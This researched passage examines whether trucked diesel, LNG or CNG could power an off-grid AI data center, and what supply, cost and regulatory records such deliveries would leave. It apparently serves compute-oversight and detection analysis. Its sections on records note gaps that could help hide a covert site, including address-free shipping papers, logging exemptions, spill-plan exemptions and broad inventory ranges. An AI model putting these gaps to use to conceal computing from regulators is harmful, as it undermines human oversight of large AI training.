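Oracle's presence in Utah was public before anyone reported the gas deliveries. In 2025, TechRadar's *Oracle's next major data center project could be gas powered* mentioned that Oracle supplied computing to xAI in Utah, drawing on an earlier Bloomberg investigation. The article was about West Texas, where Oracle might use temporary gas generators until its new campus had grid power. It did not connect the Utah site to gas trucks, and nothing published since shows that xAI's chips ran on trucked gas.

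Utah's local coverage of data centers focused on power plants and air pollution. Lehi Free Press (2026) described plans for gas plants at several campuses, including one in West Jordan, near Salt Lake City, where the data center company Novva received state approval for 200 MW in December 2024. The plant was therefore public well before the first known Certarus contract. But the permit doesn't show that trucks are supplying the plant, and nothing public links Novva to Oracle or Certarus. Novva's chief executive told reporters that the company took its electricity mainly from the grid, according to Grist's *These data center developers asked Trump for an exemption from pollution rules*.

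The site would not have stood out in a public count of data centers either. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) lists seven Utah data centers under construction, totaling 2,600 MW. Of that, 1,700 MW would be off-grid or have generation on the customer's side of the meter. A 60 MW load is about 2 percent of the 2,600 MW, so someone looking for unusual power supplies in Utah would have had larger projects to investigate first.

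Certarus's May 2026 announcement seems to be the first public report linking trucked gas to a large data center in the Salt Lake City area. By then, Oracle's deliveries had been under way for at least seven months. Certarus gave the area, the load and the month supply would begin, which an investigator could have used to look for the hub and follow the trailers. Local newspapers do not appear to have reported on the trucks before Bloomberg did.

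Drivers, hub workers and people living along the route must have seen the trailers. If the Utah site averaged 25 MW, for example, it would have received about 12 loads a day, or nearly 4,400 a year. For each load, one long trailer would have entered the site and another would have left. Neighbours may have mistaken the trailers for construction traffic, or recognised them as fuel deliveries and seen no reason to tell a reporter.

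Oracle and its partners publicly disclosed the off-grid power plant in Texas from the start. ConstructionOwners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* (October 2025) reported that VoltaGrid would build and run hundreds of gas generators to supply the Shackelford County campus. The public could learn from the news whether the county had a large AI data center, who owned it and how it made electricity.

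Readers of the same coverage would have expected pipeline gas. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Energy Transfer to Supply VoltaGrid Powering Oracle's 2.3-GW AI Data Centers* described a plan to run up to 2,300 MW of generation across Texas on gas from Energy Transfer's pipelines. In November, Argus Media's *Energy Transfer to supply gas for Oracle AI* (2025) reported that Energy Transfer would supply about 900 million cubic feet a day to three Oracle data centers, two of them in Texas. In the base case, that much gas would run about 4,300 MW. The contracts covered how the finished campuses would get their fuel, but not how the first generators would run if a pipeline was late.

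SemiAnalysis came close to disclosing the Texas arrangement a month before Bloomberg did. On September 10, 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that companies such as VoltaGrid sometimes truck CNG to a site while the permanent power plant and pipeline are unfinished. They also wrote that OpenAI was about to start operations in Shackelford County, but they did not say that trucks were supplying that campus.

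| Date | What became public | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2025 | Certarus is deploying CNG supply for about 50 MW | Customer, location, daily loads |
| October and November 2025 | Oracle's Shackelford County campus will be off-grid, with VoltaGrid's generators and pipeline gas | Any use of trucked gas |
| April 20, 2026 | Certarus will supply about 135 MW with about 200 trailers from mid-2027 | Customer, location, distance to the hub |
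| May 13, 2026 | Certarus has a hub southeast of Salt Lake City and a 60 MW customer nearby | Customer, exact site |
| July 2026 | SemiAnalysis discusses trucked gas as a fallback for Project Jupiter | Whether Oracle would use it |
| September 10, 2026 | VoltaGrid and similar companies truck CNG to unfinished sites | Names of the sites |
| October 8, 2026 | Oracle has used trucked gas in Utah and Texas and may do so in New Mexico | Loads served, trailer counts, start dates |

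The national press thus linked Oracle to trucked gas only after more than a year of deliveries. This is weak evidence that a hidden site could go undetected for as long, because a lack of interest could explain the delay just as well as a lack of visible signs. Nobody is known to have been searching for these deliveries, and Oracle had little to fear from discovery, since trucking gas to a data center is legal.

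Suppliers also had a reason to publicise their work. Shares in Superior Plus rose more than 10 percent in early trading after it announced the 135 MW contract and other new business, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Superior Plus shares up more than 10% after signing data centre deal* (2026). The company could impress investors with the contract's size and value without naming the buyer. A supplier to a secret site would lose that benefit and might have to explain a large new source of revenue to its auditors and shareholders.

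Project Jupiter attracted scrutiny much earlier because its developers needed permissions that drew public attention. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the original plan for gas turbines drew 7,155 public comments before the developers withdrew it in April 2026. The pipeline's builder then had to tell federal regulators about each delay. Outsiders could see that a very large power plant might be ready before its gas supply. SemiAnalysis was discussing truck deliveries about three months before Bloomberg reported Oracle's interest in them.

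Temporary generators can leave fewer public records. Portable piston engines that stay at a site for less than 12 months fall outside the federal permit system for stationary sources of air pollution, according to Holbrook and colleagues. An operator could use such engines for early work while a permanent plant went through review. No public evidence shows whether Oracle did so in Utah or Texas.

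### The Gaza power plant

The Gaza Strip's only power plant is a better test of the fuel arithmetic because the United Nations and other outside organisations tracked its fuel for years. In 2008, when the plant could generate about 80 MW, it needed roughly 3.5 million litres of diesel a week, or 132,000 gallons a day, to run at full output. The base case gives 126,000 gallons a day for the same load, about 5 percent less.

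Israel controlled the crossings and limited how much fuel could enter. In early 2008 it told its Supreme Court that it would allow 2.2 million litres a week, 63 percent of what the plant needed. That would support an average output of about 50 MW if the plant's heat rate stayed the same. The amount of fuel allowed across the border therefore determined the plant's output, which was far below the demand for electricity.

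The plant repeatedly shut down when fuel deliveries stopped. It closed in January 2008 and again for several weeks starting in November 2013. In August 2022 it closed about four days after Israel shut the crossings, which suggests that it had only a few days of storage. It ran out of fuel again on October 11, 2023, four days after the war began.

Fuel deliveries were unusually easy to count in Gaza. They had to pass through one or two crossings, where Israeli officials controlled every shipment, and the UN humanitarian office published regular figures on fuel and electricity supply. A data center in open country could draw on several terminals and roads, so an outsider could not count all its deliveries from one place. The owner's government could still collect similar figures by requiring fuel suppliers to report them.

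### Eskom's diesel turbines

South Africa's state electricity company, Eskom, owns two large diesel-fired turbine stations, Ankerlig near Cape Town and Gourikwa at Mossel Bay. Their combined capacity is about 2,080 MW, roughly four times the load of a 500 MW data center. Eskom built them for short periods of high demand but used them heavily in 2022 and 2023, when its coal plants kept breaking down.

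At EIA's average heat rate for oil-fired simple-cycle turbines, the two stations would burn about 4.8 million gallons a day at full output, or 600 tanker loads, but they did not run at full output for long. Eskom often cut off customers in rotation partly to rebuild its emergency reserves, which include the diesel in the turbines' tanks. A data center that burned fuel faster than trucks could replace it would also have to reduce its load.

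In November 2022, Eskom announced that it had used up its diesel budget, and South Africa's national oil company, PetroSA, released 50 million litres to keep the turbines available. The fuel would have lasted less than three days at full output, but running the turbines for only a few hours a day made it last longer.

Eskom publicly reported its diesel spending and how heavily it used the turbines, and the electricity regulator examined those costs because customers would have to pay them. The Eskom case shows that road deliveries can support generation on a very large scale for short periods. It gives much less evidence about whether they could support a constant load, because the turbines were idle for most of the year.

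### Diamond mines on a winter road

The diamond mines northeast of Yellowknife, in Canada's Northwest Territories, run around the clock on their own diesel generators. Trucks can reach them only in late winter, on a road that crews rebuild each year across frozen lakes, so the mines must bring in almost a year's fuel in about eight weeks and store it in large steel tanks.

In the base case, a mine with a constant load of 25 MW would burn 14.3 million gallons of diesel a year for electricity alone, or about 1,800 tanker loads. Delivering all of it in eight weeks would take 32 tankers a day, compared with five a day if deliveries were spread over the year. To last ten months after the road closes, the mine would need nearly 12 million gallons in storage, which would fill six tanks of the size described for a 500 MW diesel site.

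The weather can disrupt this schedule. In 2006, a mild winter kept the road open for only about six weeks, and trucks delivered fewer than 7,000 loads of fuel and other supplies to the mines. The mines had to fly in some of what they still needed. The following year, trucks carried nearly 11,000 loads, a record at the time.

A 500 MW data center on the same schedule would need about 36,000 tanker loads of diesel a year, more than three times the loads of all kinds hauled in the 2007 season. The companies that share the winter road control when each truck leaves and publish the season's total. For about ten months of the year, an observer would see almost no fuel arriving at the mines but could still see the tanks. The whole year's supply would travel on one road in a few weeks.

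## Could that much fuel be bought, and at what price?

The United States produces far more diesel and natural gas than a 500 MW site would use, but an off-grid site can buy only what suppliers within reach can load into trucks or railcars. Existing terminals could probably supply enough diesel even for a 500 MW site, but at a high price. Trucked gas is cheaper but harder to get in large quantities. A 500 MW site would need more CNG than Certarus delivered to all its customers in 2025.

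### Diesel from terminals and refineries

At a fuel terminal, drivers pull their tank trucks into loading lanes and connect hoses or arms that fill the trucks from storage tanks. A terminal with six diesel lanes, each filling two trucks an hour, could load 288 trucks a day if it worked nonstop. A 50 MW site's 10 tankers would take 3 percent of that capacity, and a 500 MW site's 98 would take 34 percent. The terminal already has other customers, many of whom want to load early in the morning, so the larger site would probably have to use several terminals and load many of its trucks at night.

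The terminals also have to receive enough diesel. If a refinery turns 30 percent of its crude oil into diesel and heating oil, it has to process about 62,000 barrels of crude a day to supply a 500 MW site. Business Standard's *Iran war pushes diesel to record high prices* (2026) notes that the United States has built only one refinery in the past 50 years, and it processes 45,000 barrels a day.

The Rocky Mountain market uses roughly 200,000 barrels of diesel and heating oil a day. A 500 MW site would take about 9 percent of that supply, and a 50 MW site less than 1 percent. Suppliers could bring in more by pipeline and train if the buyer gave enough notice. In a shortage, however, suppliers commonly limit each customer to a share of its past purchases, and a new site would have none.

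### What the closure of the Strait of Hormuz did to diesel

Diesel prices can change quickly, as they did in 2026. War broke out between the United States and Iran on February 28, and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's crude oil and LNG (Business Today, *US diesel price hits record $6.49*). In April, the head of the International Energy Agency said the conflict had shut down about 13 million barrels of oil supply a day (Truck News, *Record diesel price surge eases in US*, 2026).

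The US average retail price of diesel was $3.46 a gallon in January, before the war (Kingston, *Benchmark diesel down 8th straight week*). By early April it had reached $5.64 (FreightWaves, *Latest DOE/EIA diesel benchmark price increase adds almost 25 cts*). It was $6.35 in late October (FleetOwner, *Diesel climbs to $6.35 nationally, while gasoline prices edge lower*) but had fallen to $5.47 by December 1 (FleetOwner, *Diesel prices extend November decline as Strait of Hormuz tensions resurface*).

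| 2026 | EIA average retail price per gallon | Daily fuel bill for 500 MW at that price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | $3.46 | $2.7 million | Kingston |
| Early April | $5.64 | $4.4 million | FreightWaves |
| September 14 | $6.29 | $4.9 million | Business Today |
| October 27 | $6.35 | $5.0 million | FleetOwner |
| December 1 | $5.47 | $4.3 million | FleetOwner |

Expensive crude was only part of the cause. Business Standard reports that American refineries were running at nearly 98 percent of capacity in late August but producing less distillate (diesel and heating oil) than in 2025. Russia had banned diesel exports in July, and American exports hit a record as other countries looked for replacements. US distillate stocks fell to about 103 million barrels, the lowest for that time of year since 1951. If distillate makes up a fifth of US petroleum use, those stocks would last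 about 25 days.

An American buyer could probably still have got diesel by outbidding foreign customers, but budgeting for it would have been harder. In April, EIA assumed the conflict would end that month and forecast that diesel would peak then at just over $5.80 a gallon, according to Land Line's *Diesel prices expected to stay high as uncertainty lingers* (2026). In September, the price was well above that.

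US natural gas prices barely changed in response, probably because export plants can liquefy only a limited amount of gas for foreign buyers. In May, EIA lowered its 2026 forecast for Henry Hub, the main US benchmark gas price, from $3.67 to $3.50 per MMBtu (Land Line's *Global unrest still impacting fuel, energy markets* (2026)).

### LNG plants that fill trucks

A 500 MW site would use about 750,000 tonnes of LNG a year, a small share of what a large export terminal produces. But export terminals load ships, and few have much equipment for filling trucks. Most trucked LNG comes from much smaller plants, such as the Stabilis Solutions plant in George West, Texas, which makes about 100,000 gallons a day.

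A 50 MW site would need 129,000 gallons a day, more than that plant's output, and a 500 MW site would need the output of 13 such plants. Gas utilities also own liquefiers, but they typically run them slowly through the warmer months to fill a tank for winter. Liquefaction capacity would therefore be the first constraint at either size. A 50 MW operator might combine supplies from two or three plants, but a 500 MW operator would have to pay for new plants and wait for them to be built.

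Demand from other data centers makes spare supply harder to find. Scott Johns, chief commercial officer of Sapphire Gas Solutions, said in August 2025 that data centers called several times a week and were "purely begging for gas supply", according to LDC Gas Forums' *Gas market traders buyers warn of risks from data center demand growth* (2025). Johns was promoting his own business, but the contracts Certarus has signed since then support his claim.

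### CNG hubs and trailers

Trucked gas normally still comes from a pipeline at the loading hub. To supply 500 MW, one or more hubs would have to take 104 million cubic feet a day from pipelines with spare capacity. Gas companies already sell similar volumes directly. LDC Gas Forums reports that a subsidiary of the distributor Atmos Energy agreed to supply a data center in Abilene, Texas, with about 30 billion cubic feet a year. That would be enough for about 395 MW in the base case.

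Compressing and carrying that much gas is harder than buying it. According to Superior Plus' *Superior Announces Q4 and Full-Year 2025 Results* (2026), Certarus delivered a record 31.3 million MMBtu in 2025. That averages about 86,000 MMBtu a day. A 50 MW site would need 13 percent of that volume, and a 500 MW site would need 126 percent.

Certarus had 23 loading hubs across North America by mid-2026, according to Superior Plus (2026). Its 2025 volume averages out to about 3,700 MMBtu a day per hub. A 50 MW site would use as much gas as three average hubs supplied, and a 500 MW site would use as much as 29. A purpose-built hub could be much larger than average, and Certarus can add portable compressors.

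A data center contract would justify a new hub. Certarus is opening one in Houston based on a two-year agreement to fuel about 100 heavy trucks, whose demand it calls "base load volume". If each truck burns the equivalent of 50 gallons of diesel a day, the fleet needs about 690 MMBtu a day, one-sixteenth of what a 50 MW site burns.

Trailers are scarcer. Superior Plus managers expected Certarus to end 2023 with more than 700 trailers, about four times as many as its nearest competitor, according to a call transcript from Alpha Spread (2023). At the ratio of trailers to megawatts planned for the 135 MW contract, a 50 MW site would need about 74 trailers, or about a tenth of that fleet. A 500 MW site would need about 740, which could exceed the whole fleet, and most of the trailers already serve other customers.

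Manufacturers are building more trailers. Hexagon Agility's $100 million order could grow to $125 million if the customer exercises an option, according to Nebraska Public Media. At Baldwin's price per module, the full $125 million would buy about 245 trailers, enough for 165 MW at the same ratio of trailers to megawatts. An operator would need about three orders of that size to reach 500 MW.

Superior Plus also had to start spending long before its largest data center customer needed gas. In February 2026, it expected capital spending of about $160 million for the year. By its second-quarter call, it had raised the plan to $230 million and said spending on CNG equipment would rise in the second half to prepare for the contract starting in 2027. It had also secured the additional trailers needed to serve its contracted demand through 2030. A new customer would have to wait for more trailers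 to be built or outbid someone for existing ones.

Drivers and tractors are easier to add. Certarus used more outside trucking companies to handle its growth in the second quarter of 2026, which raised its operating costs per unit only modestly.

| Fuel | First constraint at 50 MW | First constraint at 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel | None in normal conditions | Regional supply, especially during a shortage |
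| LNG | Liquefaction, with demand above one 100,000-gallon plant's output | Liquefaction, with demand equal to 13 such plants |
| CNG | Available trailers, about 74 | Trailers, about 740, followed closely by hub compression |

### What a supply contract covers

A company that buys CNG for a data center also rents the delivery system. The 50 MW contract that Certarus announced in 2025 covers equipment, crews and remote monitoring, so the customer does not have to own trailers or employ drivers.

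The buyer would want a firm contract, which requires the supplier to deliver an agreed volume every day. The supplier would then need firm rights to gas at the hub, because in cold weather a pipeline company can cut off customers who have interruptible service.

In return, the supplier would want take-or-pay terms, which require the customer to pay for a minimum volume even if it uses less. If a 50 MW site guaranteed 80 percent of its full-load volume at $11 per MMBtu, it would owe about $35 million a year even if its chips were idle. The companies have not published whether the Certarus contracts include minimum volumes or how large they are.

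Contracts last for years because suppliers have to recover the cost of their equipment. Allan MacDonald, Superior Plus' chief executive, described data center work as "mid-temporary", in contrast to the short jobs at oil and gas well sites that are Certarus' traditional business. Several of Certarus' early data center projects have outlasted their original schedules, so a customer waiting for a pipeline would want the right to extend its contract. An operator that never expected a pipeline would want a longer contract from the start.

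Liability is difficult to settle because an interruption costs the customer far more than the missing fuel is worth. A 500 MW site of H100s would lose about $18 million each day it sat idle, while a day's gas at $11 per MMBtu would cost about $1.2 million. A supplier that promised to cover the lost computing could owe about 15 days' revenue for one missed day. It would more likely agree to pay for replacement fuel up to a limit. Contracts also commonly excuse failures caused by storms or other events outside the supplier's control, which leaves the operator to rely on storage.

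A backup supplier would help if one were large enough. Certarus' nearest competitor had roughly 175 trailers in 2023, according to Superior Plus. That many trailers could fuel about 120 MW if they served no other customers. A 50 MW operator could therefore arrange a second CNG supplier, preferably one with a hub on a different pipeline. A 500 MW operator would have to buy from most of the industry's suppliers or keep diesel on hand for generators that can burn either fuel.

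### Why large sites cannot buy load by load

A spot purchase is a single load or a short series of loads bought at the day's price, with no long-term commitment. In normal conditions, the operator of a 50 MW diesel site could buy fuel this way, since several distributors could each supply a few of the 10 tankers the site needs each day. The operator would pay more when prices rose but could change suppliers.

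At 98 tankers a day, spot buying becomes unreliable. The operator would have to find another load about every 15 minutes, and its own purchases could push up the local price. If one distributor refused to sell, the others might not have enough trucks or loading slots to make up the shortfall. The operator could instead reserve the volume, trucks and slots in advance under a contract whose price still follows the market.

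Spot purchases of CNG are impractical even at much smaller loads. The 200 trailers for the 135 MW site would cost about $100 million at Baldwin's price, roughly a third of the contract's expected revenue. Selling CNG to the same site for 90 days at the contract price would bring in only $30 million. No supplier would buy a fleet for a sale that small, so a short-term customer would depend on trailers that were already idle. A slump in drilling might free enough trailers for 50 MW, but not for 500 MW.

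### What trucked gas costs

The 135 MW contract implies a price for trucked gas if the generators run at full load for all two and a half years, or about 913 days:

Gas burned = 135 MW × 24 hours × 913 days × 9 MMBtu per megawatt-hour = 26.6 million MMBtu

Implied price = $300 million ÷ 26.6 million MMBtu = about $11.30 per MMBtu

The fuel would then cost $101 per megawatt-hour of electricity. Superior Plus gives the revenue as "more than $300 million", so the actual price could be higher. The price would also be higher if the site used less gas than assumed. $300 million works out to $16 per MMBtu if the site averages 70 percent of full load, or $15 if it uses fuel cells that need 6,750 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

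The figure may also leave out the gas itself. Customers sometimes buy their own gas and pay the trucking company only to compress and deliver it, and Superior Plus has not disclosed whether that is the case here. The operator's generators, site preparation and backup fuel would be extra either way.

Stan reports that East Daley Analytics, an energy research firm, told Bloomberg that delivered gas costs about four times the hub price once labour, equipment and the trucks' own fuel are counted. At EIA's 2026 forecast of $3.50, that is $14 per MMBtu, or $126 per megawatt-hour. If the customer in the 135 MW contract buys its gas separately, the contract's $11.30 plus EIA's 2027 forecast of $3.18 comes to about $14.50. That is close to the $14 estimate for 2026, but four times the 2027 hub price is only $12.70, so the comparison does not show whether the contract price includes the gas.

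The fourfold estimate holds only near current gas prices, because the cost of trailers and drivers doesn't depend on the price of gas. If the hub price doubled to $7, the delivered price would rise from $14 to about $17.50, not to $28. Higher diesel prices would have little effect on the delivered price. A tractor that gets six miles a gallon burns 30 gallons on a 180-mile round trip, which adds about 36 cents per MMBtu at the December retail price.

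Certarus' accounts suggest that much of the delivered price pays for equipment and profit. Its 2025 earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation were $142.5 million, or about $4.50 per MMBtu delivered. A buyer with its own trailers and compressors might save part of that but would have to supply the capital.

Suppliers publish less about the price of trucked LNG. Liquefying gas costs more than compressing it, but an LNG trailer carries nearly twice as much energy as a compressed-gas trailer, so LNG compares better on long hauls.

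### What diesel costs, and the annual bill

A large buyer would pay less than the retail price of diesel, which includes the filling station's costs and road taxes that normally do not apply to fuel for stationary generators. In both January and April 2026, the retail price was about $1.25 a gallon above the price of diesel futures, which are contracts for bulk deliveries at New York Harbor. Subtracting $1.25 from the December 1 retail price gives about $4.20 a gallon. If a truck and driver cost $120 an hour, a six-hour round trip adds 9 cents a gallon, for a delivered price of about $4.30. Local shortages could raise that price. Futures can also lag behind the price of immediate supply, as FreightWaves reported in April.

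| Fuel and price | Per MMBtu | Per megawatt-hour | 50 MW for a year | 500 MW for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline gas at $3.50, before pipeline charges | $3.50 | $32 | $14 million | $138 million |
| CNG at the price implied by the 135 MW contract | $11.30 | $101 | $44 million | $444 million |
| CNG at four times the hub price | $14.00 | $126 | $55 million | $552 million |
| Diesel at the estimated January 2026 bulk price, $2.24 a gallon | $16.30 | $147 | $64 million | $640 million |
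| Diesel at the estimated December 2026 bulk price, $4.30 a gallon | $31.30 | $282 | $123 million | $1.23 billion |
| Diesel at the December 2026 retail price, $5.47 a gallon | $39.80 | $359 | $157 million | $1.57 billion |

These figures cover fuel at constant full load in the base case. The Caterpillar engine would raise diesel costs by about 6 percent. Even before the war, diesel would have cost more than trucked CNG, and by December it cost two to three times as much.

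### Fuel cost beside the cost and revenue of the chips

Cleanview reports that an AI data center can earn as much as $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. It doesn't state a period, but the figure makes sense as annual revenue. A 500 MW site renting out 385,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would bring in $6.7 billion a year, or about $13.5 billion per gigawatt.

Based on Cleanview's figure, a 500 MW site would earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Trucked CNG would cost 7 to 11 percent of that revenue, and diesel at the December bulk price would cost 21 to 25 percent. For a single H100 drawing 1.3 kilowatts, CNG would cost 13 to 16 cents an hour and diesel 37 cents. These costs would hurt a company competing with rivals on cheaper power, but they would be smaller than the revenue gained by opening early. A site that opened a year sooner on diesel would spend $1.23 billion on fuel and earn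 at least four times as much.

A year of fuel would cost a small fraction of what the site costs to build. The Next Web reports that Project Jupiter's developers have talked of investing up to $165 billion in a 2,500 MW campus, which is $66 million per megawatt, or $33 billion for 500 MW. A year of CNG would cost less than 2 percent of that $33 billion, and a year of diesel about 4 percent. The $165 billion is an upper figure and may cover more than the first set of chips, because at Cleanview's revenue figure the site would need more than five years to earn it back even with free fuel. If the site cost half as much, a year of diesel would still be only 7 or 8 percent of the total.

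The price of fuel could deter someone running old chips for profit. If the rent for an H100 fell to 50 cents an hour, diesel would cost about three-quarters of that and CNG about a quarter to a third. A developer or government that wanted a trained model rather than rental income would compare the cost of fuel with the value of the model. The 90-day run at 100 MW would use about $61 million of diesel at the December bulk price, less than 1 percent of what the site would cost at Project Jupiter's rate.

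## What records would the purchases and deliveries leave?

A lawfully run off-grid site would leave records with its fuel supplier, trucking companies, insurers and several government agencies. A 500 MW diesel site would add about 98 deliveries to those records every day. Most of these records stay private or go only to a regulator, so the public would more likely learn of the site from its air permit application than from its truck deliveries.

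### One tanker of diesel

When a truck brings 8,000 gallons from a terminal 90 miles away, the supplier's invoice normally gives the buyer's name, delivery address, date, gallons and price. Only the supplier, the buyer and their accountants see it, unless a tax auditor or a court demands a copy.

At the terminal, the driver receives a loading ticket, also called a bill of lading. The terminal operator then includes the load in a monthly report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 720-TO* (2017), the report lists each load's carrier, date, document number, gallons and position holder, which is the company that owns the fuel while it is in the terminal. For a truck or rail car, the report includes the destination state but no address, and it does not have to name the final buyer.

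The trucking company files no matching report. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 720-CS* require carrier reports only from companies that operate barges, ships or pipelines. The IRS could see that one carrier had taken about 2,900 loads of diesel in a month, but it would have to ask the carrier where the loads went.

State fuel taxes can also create records. Generators normally burn dyed diesel, which is free of road tax because nobody may use it on the highway. In Texas, a buyer can get it by giving the seller a signed statement, but only up to 10,000 gallons a month for most uses, according to the state tax code as reproduced by FindLaw. A 50 MW site would use that much in three hours. To buy more, its operator would need a bonded user licence from the state comptroller.

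A licensed user has to report its fuel use every quarter. FindLaw's *Information Required on Dyed Diesel Fuel Bonded User's Return* lists the gallons received, sorted by date, and the gallons used. With the base-case figure of 1,572 gallons per megawatt per day, a tax official could work out the site's average load from one return:

Average load (MW) = gallons used in the quarter ÷ (days in the quarter × 1,572)

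A 50 MW site would report about 7.2 million gallons over 91 days. According to the Texas Comptroller's *Reminder to Dyed Diesel Fuel Bonded Users Recordkeeping Requirements* (2004), users must also record their stock at the start of each month and every purchase, with the seller's name. Their invoices must describe the equipment that burned the fuel.

The comptroller can check the buyer's return against the seller's. According to Public.Law's *Tex. Tax Code Section 162.217*, suppliers list certain tax-exempt sales by purchaser, carrier and terminal. But if the site buys through a distributor, the supplier's return may name the distributor instead of the site.

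### The truck and its driver

Diesel is a hazardous material, so the driver carries a shipping paper for emergency crews and inspectors. The federal rules in eCFR's *Shipping Papers* require it to list the fuel's identification number, name and hazard class. The quantity can be listed simply as "1 cargo tank", and the required description doesn't include a delivery address.

The shipper keeps a copy of the shipping papers for two years, and the trucking company keeps one for a year, according to FindLaw. Railways also keep theirs for a year, according to eCFR. Officials can ask to see these papers, but nobody sends them to a central database. A carrier that repeats the same delivery can keep a single copy, as long as it logs the date and quantity of each load.

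Drivers on the 90-mile haul could normally keep simple time records instead of electronic logs. Federal rules generally require truck drivers to use an electronic device that records the vehicle's position every hour on the road and whenever the driver starts or stops work. Drivers are exempt if they stay within 150 air miles of their base and finish within 14 hours.

Many trucking companies also pay for telematics, a tracking service that records each truck's position every few minutes. These records would show truck after truck stopping for an hour at the same gate, so of all the purchase and delivery records, they are the best evidence of the site's location. The trucking company and its tracking provider hold them, and no general US rule requires either to send the data to the government.

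Carrier registration is public but much less specific. Anyone can look up an interstate trucking company on a federal website and find its address, how many trucks and drivers it has, the kinds of cargo it carries and its liability insurance. The federal minimum for that insurance is $1 million for a carrier of diesel and $5 million for a carrier of LNG or CNG in bulk. State offices hold more records. MoDOT's *Safety Compliance Manual* (2022), from Missouri's transportation department, lists licence plates and fuel-tax returns among the things its office handles for carriers. A new company with 25 tankers might attract an analyst's attention, but its registration would not name its customers.

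The site's own insurers would know much more, but their files are private. A company that insures several million gallons of fuel beside a building full of chips would normally ask about tank sizes, spill containment and fire protection, and might send an engineer to inspect the site.

### Trailers of LNG and CNG

A trucking company that delivers LNG has to record where it delivers. FindLaw's *Who must hold a safety permit?* describes a federal permit that covers liquefied methane in containers of 3,500 gallons or more, well below the size of a full trailer. The driver of a permitted load must contact the company at each pickup and delivery. According to FindLaw, the company must record the driver, vehicle, material, date, time and location of each contact and keep the record for six months. For a 500 MW site, six months of these records would cover more than 23,000 deliveries to one address.

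It is less clear whether CNG carriers must do the same. The federal trucking regulator advised that CNG carried as a gas did not need the permit (FMCSA, 2020), but rescinded that guidance on May 19, 2026. The underlying rule refers to natural gas as a "compressed or refrigerated liquid", so the rescission does not by itself establish that CNG now needs the permit.

Gas also leaves a record before it reaches the truck, because federal rules require interstate pipelines to post online how much gas customers have scheduled at each delivery point. The pipelines also publish a quarterly list of customers with firm contracts. A loading hub that began to take 104 million cubic feet a day for a 500 MW site could appear in public data within days. The posting would identify the hub but not the data center, so an observer would still have to follow the trailers to find the site. Pipelines that operate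 within a single state generally publish less.

| Record | Who holds it | Does it identify the site? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | Supplier and buyer | Usually, by address | Private |
| Terminal report | IRS | No, only the state | Regulator |
| Dyed diesel return (Texas) | State comptroller | It names the buyer | Regulator |
| Shipping paper | Shipper and carrier | Not necessarily | Private, but officials can ask for it |
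| LNG delivery contacts | Carrier | Yes | Private, but officials can ask for it |
| Vehicle tracking | Carrier and tracking provider | Yes, by coordinates | Private |
| Registration and liability insurance | Federal trucking regulator | No | Public |
| Interstate pipeline postings | Pipeline company | No, only the hub | Public |

### Spill plans and chemical inventories

Some rules for a fixed site depend on how much fuel it stores. eCFR's *Oil Pollution Prevention* requires a spill prevention plan from most sites that can hold more than 1,320 gallons of oil in aboveground containers. A 50 MW site with seven days of diesel would hold more than 400 times that amount. The operator has to finish the plan before the site opens, and a licensed engineer has to certify that someone has visited and examined the site.

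That plan stays at the site, where an official from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can read it. The operator has to send information to EPA only after a spill of more than 1,000 gallons, or after two smaller spills within a year. That report must include the site's location, maximum storage and normal daily throughput. The daily throughput is almost exactly the figure an observer would want. The state's pollution agency also gets a copy of the report.

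The rule exempts sites whose geography alone makes a spill into navigable waters unlikely, so building a containment wall doesn't help an operator qualify. A site in a dry basin far from any river might qualify.

EPA's *Facility Response Plan (FRP) Applicability* describes a second plan, which operators must submit to EPA if their site has at least 1 million gallons of oil storage and meets one of four conditions, such as inadequate containment or a location where a spill could shut down a drinking-water intake. In the base case, 1 million gallons of diesel would last a 500 MW site 31 hours and a 50 MW site almost 13 days. A 50 MW site with seven days of diesel would therefore stay below the threshold. A 500 MW site with seven days of diesel would exceed it, but would have to submit a plan only if it also met one of the conditions. Neither plan covers LNG or CNG, because EPA does not treat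 natural gas as oil.

Hazardous-chemical inventory reports reach more people. Under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, a site generally has to report any hazardous chemical if it holds 10,000 pounds or more of it, which is about 1,430 gallons of diesel or 2,860 gallons of LNG. A full CNG trailer carries about twice that weight in gas. However, the law exempts storage that is still part of a shipment, so the operator might argue that trailers not yet connected are exempt.

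A site must send its first notice within three months of passing the threshold, then an annual report each March. Both go to the state, a local emergency planning committee and the fire department. The annual report gives the site's address and the largest amount of each chemical on hand. Residents can ask to see it, though officials in Texas have refused some requests on security grounds.

An inventory report would not necessarily look unusual, because conventional data centers also file them for their backup diesel. Companies can report quantities in ranges as wide as 1 million to 10 million pounds. Seven days of diesel for a 50 MW off-grid site weighs about 3.9 million pounds, in the same range as the backup fuel of many large data centers. The report also doesn't include how often the operator refills the tanks.

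### LNG rules and fire permits

Federal LNG safety rules would probably produce no record. They apply to tanks of any volume but exclude those that belong to the final consumer of the gas, so a data center that stored LNG for its own generators would normally be exempt. EPA's accident-prevention program covers sites with 10,000 pounds of methane but exempts methane that the site uses as fuel. A gas utility's LNG tank can therefore undergo a federal safety review that a similar tank at a data center would not.

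Local fire officials may have some of the missing records. The International Fire Code, a model that many American states and cities adopt with changes, calls for a permit to store more than 60 gallons of diesel or LNG outdoors, or more than 200 cubic feet of flammable compressed gas. Even the smallest off-grid site would store thousands of times those amounts. Access to the permits depends on local law, and some rural areas have no local fire code.

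### Why the air permit is the hardest record to avoid

The Clean Air Act's main operating permit programme covers sites that could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, with lower thresholds in places that already have polluted air. Large new diesel generators for continuous use may emit up to 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate:

50 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.67 kg per megawatt-hour = 293 tonnes, or about 320 US tons a year

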